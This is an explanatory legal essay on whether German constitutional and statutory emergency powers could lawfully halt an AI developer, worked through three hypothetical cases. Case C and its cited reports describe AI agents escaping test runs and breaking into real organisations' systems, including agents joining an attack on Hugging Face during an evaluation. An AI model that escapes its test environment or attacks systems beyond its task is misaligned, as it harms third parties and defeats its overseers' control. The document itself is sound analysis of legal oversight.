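# Emergency powers under the German Basic Law and whether they could stop an AI developer

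## What a German authority needs before it can order anyone to stop

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), or Grundgesetz, is Germany's constitution. It contains no general emergency power that would let the chancellor, the president or a minister take whatever measures a crisis seems to demand. In 1968 parliament added rules for war, insurrection and disasters, which German lawyers call the emergency constitution (Notstandsverfassung). In other crises the state has relied on specialised statutes, such as the Infection Protection Act during the COVID-19 pandemic.

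If officials judge that a company is creating a serious danger by training or operating an AI model, they may want a halt order, meaning a binding order to stop training, operating or offering an AI model or system. Whether any German authority may issue one depends first on rules that apply to every official order, including an order to close a restaurant.

### Three test cases

The same order can be lawful against one developer and unlawful against another, so the analysis needs concrete facts.

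In Case A, a company trains a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, in a German data centre. German officials can reach the staff, the hardware and the power supply. But the company has put nothing on the market, nobody outside it has used the model, and the model has harmed no one yet.

In Case B, a US company serves a model to users in Germany. The danger may be just as great, but the engineers and servers are abroad, so German officials can reach little more than the service's users and business partners.

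In Case C, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser or a command line) have escaped a developer's test run and are breaking into other computer systems from rented German servers. Harm is under way, the developer may not know where its agents are, and the firm that rents out the servers may have done nothing wrong. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The German servers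 are an assumption of the case.

### The statutory basis

A halt order interferes with the freedom to practise an occupation under Article 12 of the Basic Law, which for a company means running its business, and with property rights under Article 14. Both articles expressly allow Parliament to limit these rights by statute. A developer might also invoke the freedom of research in Article 5(3), which has no such clause. German courts weigh that freedom against other constitutional values, such as the right to life in Article 2(2), and still expect a statute behind any restriction. Whether a commercial training run counts as research is open to argument.

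These articles rest on the Vorbehalt des Gesetzes (reservation of statute), the principle that the administration may generally act only where an act of parliament authorises it. No article states this principle explicitly. *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the research service of the federal parliament (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that some lawyers derive it from Article 20(3), which binds the executive to the law, while others treat it as constitutional custom. In the research service's own view, it follows from parliamentary democracy, the rule of law and the basic rights together. The argument from democracy is that the parliament, the Bundestag, is the only federal organ that voters elect directly, so it should decide whether officials may act at all.

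An official drafting a halt order must therefore name the provision that authorises it. A ministerial regulation can authorise the order only if an act of parliament has empowered the minister to issue that regulation and has fixed the content, purpose and scope of the power, as Article 80(1) requires. EU regulations apply directly in Germany and can also authorise one, so the EU AI Act is relevant too.

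In Case B, the company is a US corporation, so it is not one of the "domestic legal persons" to which Article 19(3) extends the basic rights. An order against it would still need a statutory basis if the reservation of statute rests on democracy and the rule of law as well as on basic rights. An order to cut off the service would also affect the rights of users and partner firms in Germany.

Officials most easily go wrong by mistaking a task for a power. Paul Kirchhof, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, explains in his lecture notes on police law (Kirchhof (2011), *Leitsätze und Schaubilder Nr. 2*) that where the police can avert a danger only by interfering with a basic right, they need a statutory power to act as well as a provision assigning them the task. He derives this rule from Article 20(3). If an act made a federal agency responsible for AI safety, the agency could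 hire experts, follow the research, invite the developer to a meeting and ask it to pause. If the developer declined, the agency could not order it to stop without a second provision setting out what the agency may order, against whom and under what conditions.

Article 1(1) obliges all state authority to protect human dignity, and German courts also read a duty to protect life into Article 2(2). These duties can be a reason for parliament to legislate, but they do not give an individual official power over a third party.

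### Federation or Land

An order to stop needs a statute, and the right authority has to use it. Germany has sixteen federal states, the Länder (singular Land), which carry out government functions unless the Basic Law provides otherwise (Article 30). Likewise, the Federation may legislate only on subjects that the Basic Law assigns to it, most of which are listed in Articles 73 and 74.

Neither list mentions artificial intelligence, though nuclear energy has its own entry. Both also omit the general law of averting dangers, which is why each Land has its own police act. A federal statute on dangerous AI would probably rest on the entry for "the law relating to economic matters" in Article 74(1). Under Article 72(2), the Federation may use that entry only so far as a federal rule is necessary in the national interest to secure equivalent living conditions or legal or economic unity. That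 condition looks manageable because developers and customers are spread across the country. Some aspects of a case might instead fall under exclusive federal powers, such as defence, civil protection or telecommunications.

Under Article 83, the Länder are mainly responsible for carrying out federal law. *COVID-19 Is a Severe Test for Germany's Postwar Constitution* (Stelzenmüller and Denney, 2020) contrasts this with the United States and Canada, where each level of government both makes and carries out the laws in its own fields. A German federal minister may therefore have no power to apply a valid federal statute.

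The Federation can get around this, but only with preparation. For any subject on which it can legislate, it may set up a federal authority by statute (Article 87(3)) and let that authority issue orders itself. Alternatively, a federal statute may allow the Federal Government to instruct the Länder in particular cases (Article 84(5)), but the statute needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the Land governments sit.

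The division affects each test case differently. In Case A, the natural authority to contact first is the Land where the data centre stands. In Case C, the servers could easily be in several Länder, whose police would each act under a different statute. In Case B, no Land is closer to the matter than any other, and relations with foreign states are a federal affair under Article 32(1).

### Proportionality

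To be lawful, an order needs a statutory basis and a competent authority, and it must also be proportionate. Anna-Bettina Kaiser, a professor of public law at Humboldt University in Berlin, writes in *The State of Exception under German Law and the Current Pandemic* (2020) that the weight of this test in German courts is hard to overestimate. She gives the standard formula, under which a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary to further that aim, and not be out of proportion to it.

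In Case A, the aim, such as preventing attacks on hospital networks, will cause no difficulty. The order is suitable if it furthers that aim at all, even if it does not fully achieve it. The developer will argue that a German order changes nothing because it can move the training run to another country within days. Its lawyers will probably spend most of their time on necessity. An order fails this step if a milder measure would work equally well. Candidates include having the training cluster cut off from the internet, letting outside evaluators in, and forbidding release while training goes on. At the last step, the court weighs the burden on the developer against the danger the order averts. A two-week pause is a much lighter burden than an order to delete the trained model.

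The test is weaker in a crisis than this list suggests. Kaiser draws two reasons from the pandemic litigation. Almost any measure looks proportionate when hundreds of thousands of lives are at stake, and the courts defer to the executive on suitability and necessity because they know no more than it does.

I would expect only her first reason to carry over fully to AI.

During the pandemic, courts and ministries read the same reports from a single federal institute. In a dispute over an unreleased model, the developer would hold most of the evidence and could have its own engineers testify. The authority would have to explain why its assessment of the danger is better than theirs.

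The equality clause in Article 3(1) also requires an authority that halts one developer to have a good reason for leaving alone a rival with a comparable model. Some businesses successfully challenged pandemic closures in court with this kind of argument. Article 19(2) protects the "essence" of every basic right, however strong the state's reasons for restricting it. Kaiser wants courts to rely on this protection more in crises, though she concedes that as of late 2020 they had not done so.

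### What parliament must decide itself

A one-sentence statute allowing a minister to take "all necessary measures" against dangerous AI would probably not be enough to authorize the most serious measures. Under the essential-matters doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie), parliament itself must decide the questions that are essential to basic rights, and the more serious the measure, the more precise the statute must be.

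In the leading decision, from 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the basic choice for or against the peaceful use of nuclear energy was an essential one. It has since held consistently that parliament must take all essential decisions in fundamental areas itself. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste list the factors that lawyers use to identify such decisions: first the intensity of the interference with basic rights, then the number of people affected, long-term effects, serious financial consequences and effects on the community at large. In the Court's view, fierce political controversy does not make a question essential, though some scholars disagree.

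Two examples from school law show how the doctrine works. Expelling a pupil, especially from an entire type of school, is a severe interference, so a statute cannot merely mention expulsion and leave all the conditions to a ministry. Making a pupil repeat a year is much less severe, so the Court let parliament leave the conditions to a regulation. By analogy, a fairly general provision could authorize a short pause while experts inspect a model. A permanent ban on training, or a rule that stops a whole class of models, would need a statute that sets out the conditions.

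The 1978 decision also supports a counter-argument. Where facts change quickly, a detailed statute may protect people worse than a flexible one, and parliament's expertise has limits. Statutes may therefore use open terms if courts can give them a definite meaning by interpretation, and lawyers accept this particularly for forecasts and risk assessments. This argument applies strongly to AI. It allows parliament to leave out technical detail, but parliament must still decide whether officials may shut a developer down. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste admit that exactly what parliament must decide itself, and what it may leave open, is an unsolved problem. The answer can also change, as it did in the pandemic, when courts at first mostly tolerated business closures under a broadly worded clause but within months demanded a specific one.

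### Why an emergency does not change the rules

Under Germany's previous constitution, a grave enough emergency could displace these requirements. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919 allowed the president, when public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, to take the measures necessary to restore them, using armed force if needed. He could also temporarily revoke seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression and property. In *Germany*, a study of emergency law-making, Starski counts more than 250 uses of Article 48 between the wars. Stelzenmüller and Denney attribute 136 uses to Friedrich Ebert, president from 1919 to 1925. By the end of the 1920s, governments used the clause almost permanently to get round a deadlocked parliament. In 1933 an emergency decree let Hitler put the country under what amounted to martial law without ever revoking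 the constitution.

In 1949 the drafters deliberately gave nobody the power to issue emergency decrees, and in Article 80 they also limited ordinary executive rule-making.

Pressure to fill the gap came partly from a 1955 treaty under which the United States, Britain and France kept certain rights to protect their troops in West Germany. According to the treaty text that Starski quotes, those rights would lapse once German authorities had obtained similar powers, including the ability to deal with a serious disturbance of public security and order. A West German government that wanted full sovereignty therefore had a reason to pass emergency laws. Students and trade unionists protested. Fritz Bauer, the attorney general of Hesse, objected that the criminal code, the courts and the domestic intelligence offices were already enough to deal with an internal threat, and that the government's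 draft could be interpreted almost without limit.

The Bundestag adopted the amendment on 30 May 1968. Wojak's *Imminent danger!* records that 100 members and one member from Berlin voted against it, and that it passed with 53 votes more than the required two-thirds majority. The amendment was deliberately unlike Article 48. It set separate rules for different kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions.

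Kaiser describes the break with Weimar as a move from suspending rights to restricting them. Under a suspension model, which France developed in the 1840s and Prussia later adopted, declaring an emergency suspends certain rights, and nobody can rely on them in court until it ends. Under the Basic Law's restriction model, rights stay in force and the state has to justify each measure that restricts them. She acknowledges that the two models can converge in practice, since the bans on demonstrations in spring 2020 left very little freedom of assembly. But the procedural difference remains large, because a developer that receives a halt order during a national crisis can still go to court, plead its basic rights and ask which statute authorizes the order.

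Her other point is that the list of emergencies has no catch-all clause. If a crisis fits none of the categories in the constitution, the state has to handle it with ordinary law. Bauer had worried about officials who would not accept this limit. He quoted the view of Carl Schmitt, a jurist who supported the Nazi state, that in an extreme case any state organ able to act will do what is necessary, outside the constitution or against it. A halt order justified by that theory would have no statutory basis, and an administrative court would have to set it aside. To stop the developer in any of the three cases, officials must therefore fit the facts into one of the emergency articles as written or find their power in an ordinary statute.

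## State of tension and state of defence

The Basic Law's articles on war can give the state wide powers over private companies, and a model that can break into power stations sounds like a matter for national defence. A state of defence (Verteidigungsfall) begins when parliament determines that Germany is under armed attack or about to be. A state of tension (Spannungsfall) comes before that and lets authorities use certain defence statutes early. The Federal Republic has never declared either, according to vbw's *Die Rolle der Wirtschaft im Verteidigungsfall* (2026), a guide for companies by the Bavarian business association.

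### How a state of defence begins

Article 115a of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* allows a state of defence only if the federal territory is "under attack by armed force or imminently threatened with such an attack". The Federal Government applies to the Bundestag, which must determine that this condition is met by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members. The Bundesrat must consent, and the Federal President then promulgates the determination. A minister who wanted to use a state of defence to stop a training run would therefore have to persuade the cabinet and both chambers that Germany was under armed attack or about to be.

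If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the Joint Committee (Gemeinsamer Ausschuss) decides instead. According to the parliamentary research service's *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (2025), this substitute parliament has 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag in proportion to the strength of the party groups and 16 from the Bundesrat, one for each Land. Members of the Federal Government may not sit on it. Its decision also requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of its members.

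Article 115a(4) applies when armed force has already struck the federal territory and the competent federal bodies, including the committee, cannot determine a state of defence at once. The determination then counts as made when the attack began, and the president announces that time later. The rule does not cover imminent attacks, so nobody could use it to stop a model before it had done any harm.

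### What changes once it has begun

Command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. Under Article 115f, the Federal Government may deploy the Federal Police throughout the country and instruct Land governments or, in urgent matters, Land authorities directly. In Case A, a federal minister could then instruct the Land where the data centre is located, but only on how to use powers the Land already has.

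The changes to lawmaking matter more. The Federation may legislate on subjects that normally belong to the Länder, with the Bundesrat's consent (Article 115c). When the Federal Government marks a bill as urgent, the two chambers debate it together instead of one after the other, and there is no mediation procedure (Article 115d). Lawyers disagree on whether the Bundesrat keeps its right to object to bills that do not need its consent.

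The Joint Committee can also pass statutes if it first finds, by the same double majority, that the Bundestag faces insurmountable obstacles to meeting in time or has no quorum. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the measure must be one that cannot wait. These statutes temporarily override conflicting law and lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. The Joint Committee cannot amend the Basic Law. In a real war, halting AI models would still require a new statute, though parliament or the Joint Committee could pass one very quickly.

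The effect on basic rights is small. Article 115c(2) allows a statute to set provisional rules on compensation for expropriation and let the police hold a person for up to four days where no judge could act sooner. Article 12a allows compulsory service and restrictions on leaving a job. Otherwise the developer's rights stay in force, as in any other crisis. Article 115g protects the Federal Constitutional Court and its judges from interference.

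### The state of tension and two easier routes

Some defence and civil protection statutes contain a clause under which authorities may apply them only in accordance with Article 80a. Parliament has already passed these statutes, but they do not apply in normal times. A state of defence makes them applicable, and so does a state of tension, which the Bundestag can declare with two thirds of the votes cast and without the Bundesrat's consent.

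The Basic Law does not define a state of tension. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste, drawing on the legal affairs committee's 1968 report and later commentaries, describe it as heightened international tension or a foreign policy conflict with a considerable probability of leading to an armed attack on Germany. A state of tension automatically revives conscription, which Germany suspended in 2011, and allows the armed forces to guard civilian property and direct traffic as far as their defence mission requires it.

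The Bundestag can also activate a single provision without declaring a state of tension. German lawyers call this the Zustimmungsfall, or case of consent. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough, except for certain labour duties under Article 12a, which need two thirds. A governing coalition normally has a simple majority, so this route is politically easier. But according to the commentaries that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste cite, it still requires a foreign policy conflict comparable to a state of tension, though perhaps a slightly milder one.

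Article 80a(3) also allows German authorities to apply the dormant statutes on the basis of a decision by an international body acting under an alliance treaty, in practice mainly NATO. The Federal Government must approve the decision, but the Bundestag does not vote beforehand. A majority of the Bundestag's members can later demand that the government rescind the measures. vbw goes too far in treating this as equivalent to a state of defence. Authorities may act only "on the basis of and in accordance with" the alliance's decision, which does not trigger the new legislative powers in Articles 115c to 115e.

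### What the dormant statutes allow

In January 1963 the Federal Government sent parliament a bill on securing supplies for defence, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Sicherstellung von Leistungen* (1963). It led to the Economic Security Act (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz), which lets the government issue ordinances about goods, services and means of production. The most relevant ordinance here appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2004). Even after a decision under Article 80a, authorities may use this ordinance only when, and to the extent that, the Federal Economics Ministry activates it by a further ordinance.

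Once active, it comes closer to a halt order than anything else in defence law. Section 6(1) lets the competent authority oblige companies to maintain, produce, move, use or hand over "ihre Produktionsmittel" (their means of production), ahead of competing commitments. Under section 6(2) the authority can also order "das Unterlassen", meaning that the company must refrain from such acts. The general administration at district level decides, so a county office could issue such an order to a frontier developer. The office must order immediate enforcement, which normally means that a legal challenge does not suspend the order. A company that disobeys commits an offence.

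The ordinance does not mention computing capacity, so whether this covers it is a matter of interpretation. The services it lists are repairs, maintenance and work on buildings and technical installations, so an authority could hardly order a cloud company to supply computing as a service. But the servers a company uses to earn money are plausibly means of production, and if so, the authority could tell the company how to use them. The ministry could also ration AI chips, since section 7 provides for limits on the delivery, purchase or use of goods.

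If the armed forces urgently needed processors to analyse satellite images and could not rent enough in time, the county office could order the data centre in Case A to do that work first. The training run would then stop for lack of hardware.

The office could not order the same stop on the ground that the model is dangerous. Section 1(2) limits every measure to securing supplies "für Zwecke der Verteidigung" (for purposes of defence), including what the civilian population needs. Measures are also allowed only if market methods have failed or would be too slow or disproportionately expensive, and the authority may do no more than is indispensable. Shutting down a data centre would secure no supplies except the electricity it frees up, and the 2004 ordinance leaves electricity to a separate ordinance on load distribution. In a wartime power shortage, officials might have good reason to cut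 off such a large consumer, but the reason would be how much electricity it uses, regardless of the model it was training.

The Federal Requisitioning Act (Bundesleistungsgesetz) is broader. According to vbw, it covers companies in every industry and lets authorities claim movable property, buildings and work. An authority could probably use it to take over servers or a whole data centre, usually in return for compensation, and then leave the training run switched off. A court would still ask what defence purpose the requisition served, and stopping the previous user would be a weak justification unless that user was helping an enemy.

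The telecommunications rules, now part of the Telecommunications Act, are even less suitable. They exist to keep a minimum of services running and to give priority to users such as public authorities. vbw warns ordinary companies that they may have to wait behind these priority users. An overloaded network might slow the US service in Case B for German users, but an official would struggle to find a power in these rules to block it.

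vbw writes that the defence statutes mostly rely on general clauses and could, if grave dangers made it indispensable, put the entire economy under state planning. That is a fair description of how many measures they permit. It is a poor guide to the permitted reasons, and a halt order fails on the reasons.

On 1 July 2026 the cabinet adopted key points for reforming the security statutes, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund will gesetzliche Vorgaben für Notlagen ausweiten* (2026). Ministries are to examine whether authorities should be able to use the statutes before an external emergency. The key points focus mainly on food, health care and water, but they also list information technology among the critical dependencies that need review. The cabinet aims to adopt the bills by 2027.

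### Can a cyberattack be armed force?

All these powers depend on an armed attack or a serious prospect of one. Article 115a does not mention computers. No court has had to decide whether malicious code can amount to armed force, because nobody has declared a state of defence.

International law offers the best guide. In its 1986 judgment on US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from lesser uses of force by its "scale and effects". Germany's 2021 position paper on international law in cyberspace applies the same test to cyber operations, so the damage matters more than the means. A cyber operation that killed many people by crashing trains or shutting down hospitals across the country could qualify as an armed attack, because a bombing raid with the same results would. Stealing documents from a ministry would not qualify.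 The paper also lists other factors, including how severe and immediate the effects are, how deeply the attackers intruded, and how well they organised and coordinated the operation.

It makes sense to read "armed force" in Article 115a in the same way, because both rules determine when a state may defend itself by military means. The government has been reluctant to go into detail. When members of the Bundestag asked whether it had taken legal advice on when a purely digital attack would justify a state of tension or defence, it replied that it had taken no outside advice (Bundesregierung's *Cyberkriegsführung und Cyberkriegsverteidigung* (2023)). It also said that it kept no data on cyberattacks comparable in extent and effect to physical ones. It did state clearly that spying that disrupts nothing is not an armed operation.

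Attributing damage to a state is harder than measuring it. A state is responsible for its own army and intelligence services, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict test for control in the Nicaragua case. It held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contras did, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. By this standard, a government is not responsible for a developer's accident merely because it subsidised the data centre or bought the model.

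### Harm from a private developer's model

Suppose the agents in Case C disable the control systems of several power grids and people die. The scale and effects might well be comparable to those of a military strike. The agents would also not need a state behind them, at least in the German government's view. The government accepts in its position paper that non-state groups, such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State, can carry out armed attacks.

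But those groups meant to attack, whereas in Case C nobody has decided to use force against Germany. If a chemical plant across the border exploded and poisoned a German town, the result could be as deadly as shelling, but Germans would call it a catastrophe rather than an attack. An escaped AI agent looks more like that explosion than like a military attack, even if the developer was reckless.

The drafters plainly had in mind an opponent with whom Germany could one day make peace. Article 115a(5) deals with declarations under international law about the state of defence, and Article 115l with the conclusion of peace. Article 115a does not specify who must use the armed force, so read literally it might cover a system that destroyed infrastructure without any human wanting it to, but these other provisions make that reading hard to sustain.

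The answer changes if a foreign state uses the model, for example if its intelligence service steals the model and uses it against German hospitals, or if its government directs the developer to do so. The foreign state is then attacking Germany, and whether the attack justifies a state of defence depends on the scale-and-effects test, regardless of the developer's private status. A credible threat of such an attack could also justify a state of tension, but a model's dangerous capabilities alone could not, because they do not amount to a conflict with another state.

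### Are the external emergency rules exhaustive?

Some officials might accept all this and still argue that the rules on external emergencies should cover other disasters of the same size. Their best support comes from the constitutional commentator Otto Depenheuer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that he considers Article 80a applicable in internal emergencies too, while other commentators confine it to external ones. The Basic Law does not define a state of tension, which leaves some room for his reading.

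The arguments for the narrower view are stronger. Article 80a concerns statutes on defence, including the protection of civilians, and the 1968 committee report tied it to conflicts with other countries. If a two-thirds vote could turn any grave danger into a state of tension, the separate conditions for internal emergencies would lose much of their purpose.

Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who later became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, argued in 1978 that the Basic Law had repressed the problem of the unforeseen emergency. He proposed amending the constitution to solve it. That proposal is hard to cite in support of a halt order today, because it implies that the present text does not grant the power to issue one.

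Even if Depenheuer is right, a vote under Article 80a activates only the existing defence statutes. To use them against an AI developer, the county office would still have to show that it was securing supplies for defence.

### The 2025 call for a state of tension and the 2026 intelligence reform

In September 2025, after Russian drones had entered European airspace, the Christian Democrat member of parliament Roderich Kiesewetter called for a state of tension. In the same week, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany was not at war but no longer at peace. Kiesewetter's call did not have majority support in the Bundestag, let alone two-thirds support.

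The proposal to declare a state of tension over drones had almost no chance of getting enough votes. With all 630 members voting, a declaration needs 420 votes. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together won 413 seats in the 2025 election, so even if they had all agreed, they would have needed votes from the Left or the far-right AfD. The declaration would also have revived conscription, which was out of proportion to the drone problem. A government worried about an AI model would need the same majority and would have a weaker case that an armed attack was likely.

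Since then the coalition has focused on ordinary legislation. The cabinet approved a reform of the intelligence services on 12 August 2026, and the Bundestag passed it on 13 November, according to *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026). The bill still has to go through the Bundesrat, and the Federal President must sign and promulgate it before it can enter into force.

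The cabinet's bill would let the foreign intelligence service, the BND, manipulate the IT infrastructure of foreign actors during a cyberattack on Germany, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Geheimdienstreform* (2026) explained. This power does not depend on a state of defence. In a state of defence, the BND could go further and carry out sabotage, according to n-tv's *BND soll künftig auch im Ausland zuschlagen dürfen* (2026).

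An earlier ministerial draft went furthest in what it demanded of companies. In a state of tension or defence, the BND could have required them to lend it specialists, share their IT systems or make rooms available. Under the draft's own version of the case of consent, the government would have proposed activating the emergency powers, and the Parliamentary Control Panel, a small group of Bundestag members who oversee the intelligence services, would have approved. The full Bundestag would not have voted, and nobody would have had to publish the decision. Peter Schantz, a former senior ministry official, judged this arrangement unconstitutional in an opinion for a civil liberties group.

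Leisegang and Biselli (2026) reported in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the coalition was still amending the bill three days before the vote, so the final statute may differ from the draft. Under the draft, a duty to share IT systems with the BND would give the agency computing capacity for its own work, but not a general power to forbid a company to train a model.

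### The three cases

In Case A the war articles give no basis for a halt order, because the company is training a model that has harmed nobody and no foreign state is threatening Germany with it. If a state of tension existed for another reason, the authorities could claim the data centre's capacity for defence and so interrupt the training run. If they used that power as a pretext for a safety measure, the developer would have a good chance of overturning the order in court.

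Case B fails as well. An American company that offers a dangerous service is not an armed attacker, and neither is the United States for allowing it. Even an activated Economic Security Ordinance would help little, because it applies to businesses with an establishment in Germany and the relevant servers are abroad.

Case C comes closest because harm is already under way. It would meet the threshold only if the damage reached the level of a military attack and a foreign state or another hostile group was directing the agents. Investigators may need weeks to establish that, while the firm renting out the servers could switch them off in minutes. The BND's planned power over foreign actors' systems might help against machines abroad, but the servers in Case C are in Germany, so officials would have to rely on police law and civilian cyber defence.

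## Internal emergency and disaster assistance

The articles on war fail mainly because they require a hostile state or armed group. The Basic Law also has rules for grave dangers that do not come from a foreign attacker. Articles 91 and 87a(4) cover an internal emergency (innerer Notstand), an imminent danger to the existence or free democratic order of the Federation or a Land. Article 35(2) and (3) provide for disaster assistance, help from police, federal agencies and the armed forces after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. An official who cannot prove who is behind the agents in Case C might reasonably try these articles next.

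### A danger to the state itself

The core of Article 91 has been in the Basic Law since 1949. A Land that faces an internal emergency may call in the police of other Länder and, since 1968, the Federal Police and the staff and facilities of other authorities. If the Land is unwilling or unable to fight the danger, the Federal Government may take command of that Land's police and those of other Länder. If the danger extends beyond one Land, the Federal Government may also give instructions to Land governments. It can take these steps without a vote in the Bundestag, but the Bundesrat can end the federal takeover of the police at any time.

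The threshold for using Article 91 is high. The Federal Constitutional Court reduced the free democratic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law in 2017, when it considered banning the far-right party NPD. Commentators generally understand the existence of the state as its territory, unity and independence. Heavy loss of life does not meet either test by itself. COVID-19 had killed almost 3,000 people in Germany by Easter 2020, but it endangered neither the state's existence nor its democratic order, according to *Critique and Crisis* (2020), a Verfassungsblog essay on the German response. An AI model could therefore help someone spread a pathogen that killed thousands of people without triggering Article 91. AI agents that seized control of the government's networks, or falsified the count in a federal election, would come much closer to the threshold.

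Even in those cases, Article 91 would only change who commands the police. According to the essay, Article 91, unlike Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, neither shifts power to the executive nor permits special interference with basic rights. The Federal Government could send police from five Länder to surround a data centre, but police law would still determine whether they could go in and switch off the servers.

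Article 87a(4) adds the armed forces as a last resort. The cabinet may use them only if the conditions for a federal takeover under Article 91(2) exist and the Land police and the Federal Police are not enough. The troops may then protect civilian property and fight organised insurgents armed with military weapons. Neither task has much to do with software, because soldiers at the gate of a substation cannot keep out an agent that enters through the network, and an agent is not an armed insurgent in any ordinary sense. No German government has deployed troops under this provision, and the Bundestag or the Bundesrat could end such a deployment at any time.

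### Who can call for help after a disaster

Article 35 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* begins by requiring all federal and Land authorities to give each other legal and administrative assistance (Amtshilfe). In particularly serious cases, a Land may also ask for help from the Federal Police if its own police could not do their job without it, or could do it only with great difficulty. This provision, the first sentence of Article 35(2), does not require a disaster, so it is the easiest of these provisions to use in Case C.

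The second sentence of Article 35(2) covers regional disasters. After a natural disaster or an especially grave accident, the affected Land may call on the Federal Police, the armed forces, the police of other Länder, and the staff and facilities of other authorities. The Land decides whether to ask for help, and the helpers normally work under its direction.

If the disaster endangers more than one Land, Article 35(3) lets the Federal Government act without a request. It may instruct Land governments to lend police to other Länder and send the Federal Police and the armed forces to support the Land police. The measures must stop when the danger is over, or earlier if the Bundesrat demands it.

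Soldiers can do much less under the general duty of assistance than under the disaster rules. According to *Abwehr von Drohnen durch die Bundeswehr im Inland* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), soldiers acting under Article 35(1) are technical helpers who may supply equipment and expertise but may not coerce anyone. In a disaster, they may act as part of the executive and use force. During the pandemic, the armed forces provided doctors, nurses and equipment as technical help in 14 of the 16 Länder. "Amtshilfe" is often used for both kinds of help, even in the government's 2025 drone bill. An official who is offered "Amtshilfe" by the armed forces should therefore ask which paragraph of Article 35 it rests on.

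### Why none of this is a power over companies

The wording of these articles imposes no obligations on companies or private persons. The articles let a Land request police forces, administrative staff and troops, and let the Federal Government direct them. Any instructions under them are addressed to Land governments or police forces. The "facilities" in Articles 35 and 91 belong to other public authorities, so they do not include a private data centre.

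The federal power to instruct Land governments is also narrower in a disaster than in an internal emergency. In an internal emergency, Article 91(2) allows the Federal Government to issue whatever instructions are necessary to combat the danger, so a federal minister acting for the cabinet could tell a Land to use its police powers against a particular data centre. In a disaster, Article 35(3) allows the Federal Government only to tell a Land to make police available to other Länder.

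The power to send someone to fight a disaster does not imply the power to do what the fight requires. An official who argued that it did would be confusing a task with a power, the mistake that Kirchhof warned of in police law. That reading would also give the executive a free hand in any sufficiently grave accident, which the drafters rejected when they abandoned the Weimar model.

### The aviation-security rulings

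The Federal Constitutional Court worked out the limits of Article 35 in three rulings on the Aviation Security Act (Luftsicherheitsgesetz) of 2005. Parliament passed the Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against human lives. In the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the First Senate, one of the Court's two chambers, declared the provision void because killing innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity. It also held that Article 35 did not allow the armed forces to use specifically military weapons.

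Bavaria and Hesse had challenged other parts of the act before the Second Senate, which took a different view of the weapons. When the two Senates disagree on a point of law, all the judges decide it together. In July 2012 the plenary of the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) partly abandoned the 2006 position, and the Second Senate decided the case in 2013.

The Court accepted in 2006 that an "accident" can include harm someone causes on purpose. The research service describes this as the majority view among commentators, who count terrorist attacks and hijackings as accidents. So in Case C, it makes no difference under Article 35 whether the agents escaped by mistake, because the developer was reckless or because a criminal released them.

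The authorities also do not have to wait for the damage to occur. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) held that an almost certain disaster is enough. The 2012 decision specified that the course of events leading to the accident must already have begun, and that catastrophic damage must be almost certain to follow shortly unless someone intervenes. A hijacked plane heading for a stadium meets this test, but a training run does not fit it well. Even if the accident is said to begin when training begins, nobody can show with near certainty that a catastrophe will follow within days, and experts disagree about whether it will follow at all.

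The scale must be exceptional too. The Federal Administrative Court, in a definition that the research service quotes, requires an exceptional situation of catastrophic dimension across a wide area, far beyond an ordinary accident. It is not enough that the police or fire brigade cannot cope. The 2012 decision also excluded dangers from a crowd of demonstrators, because a government could otherwise use Article 35 to avoid the stricter conditions for deploying troops in Article 87a(4). If the agents in Case C copied customer records from twenty companies, that would be a serious crime but not an especially grave accident. If they shut down the control systems of a region's hospitals and patients began to die, the authorities would have a strong argument that it was one.

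Troops who help in a disaster are normally limited to the methods the police use. Since a 2012 ruling by the Court, they may also use specifically military weapons, but only against events of catastrophic dimension and as a last resort. The research service describes these as weapons the police do not have, such as fighter jets. On that description, an offensive cyber tool that only the armed forces possess would probably count as one, so troops could not use it against a medium-sized outbreak of rogue agents. Reinhard Gaier, the only judge to dissent, objected that the majority had in effect amended the constitution. The research service warns that the phrase "catastrophic dimension", which the Court invented, leaves room for uncertain or premature forecasts.

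The 2005 act let the defence minister, in agreement with the interior minister, deploy troops in a supra-regional disaster when the cabinet could not decide in time. The Federal Constitutional Court had already explained in its 2006 press release that time is nearly always short in an air emergency, so individual ministers would replace the Federal Government regularly rather than exceptionally. According to the court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), the Second Senate declared this urgent power void and upheld the rest of the provisions under review. Article 35(3) gives the decision to the Federal Government, meaning the chancellor and the ministers together, however urgent the case.

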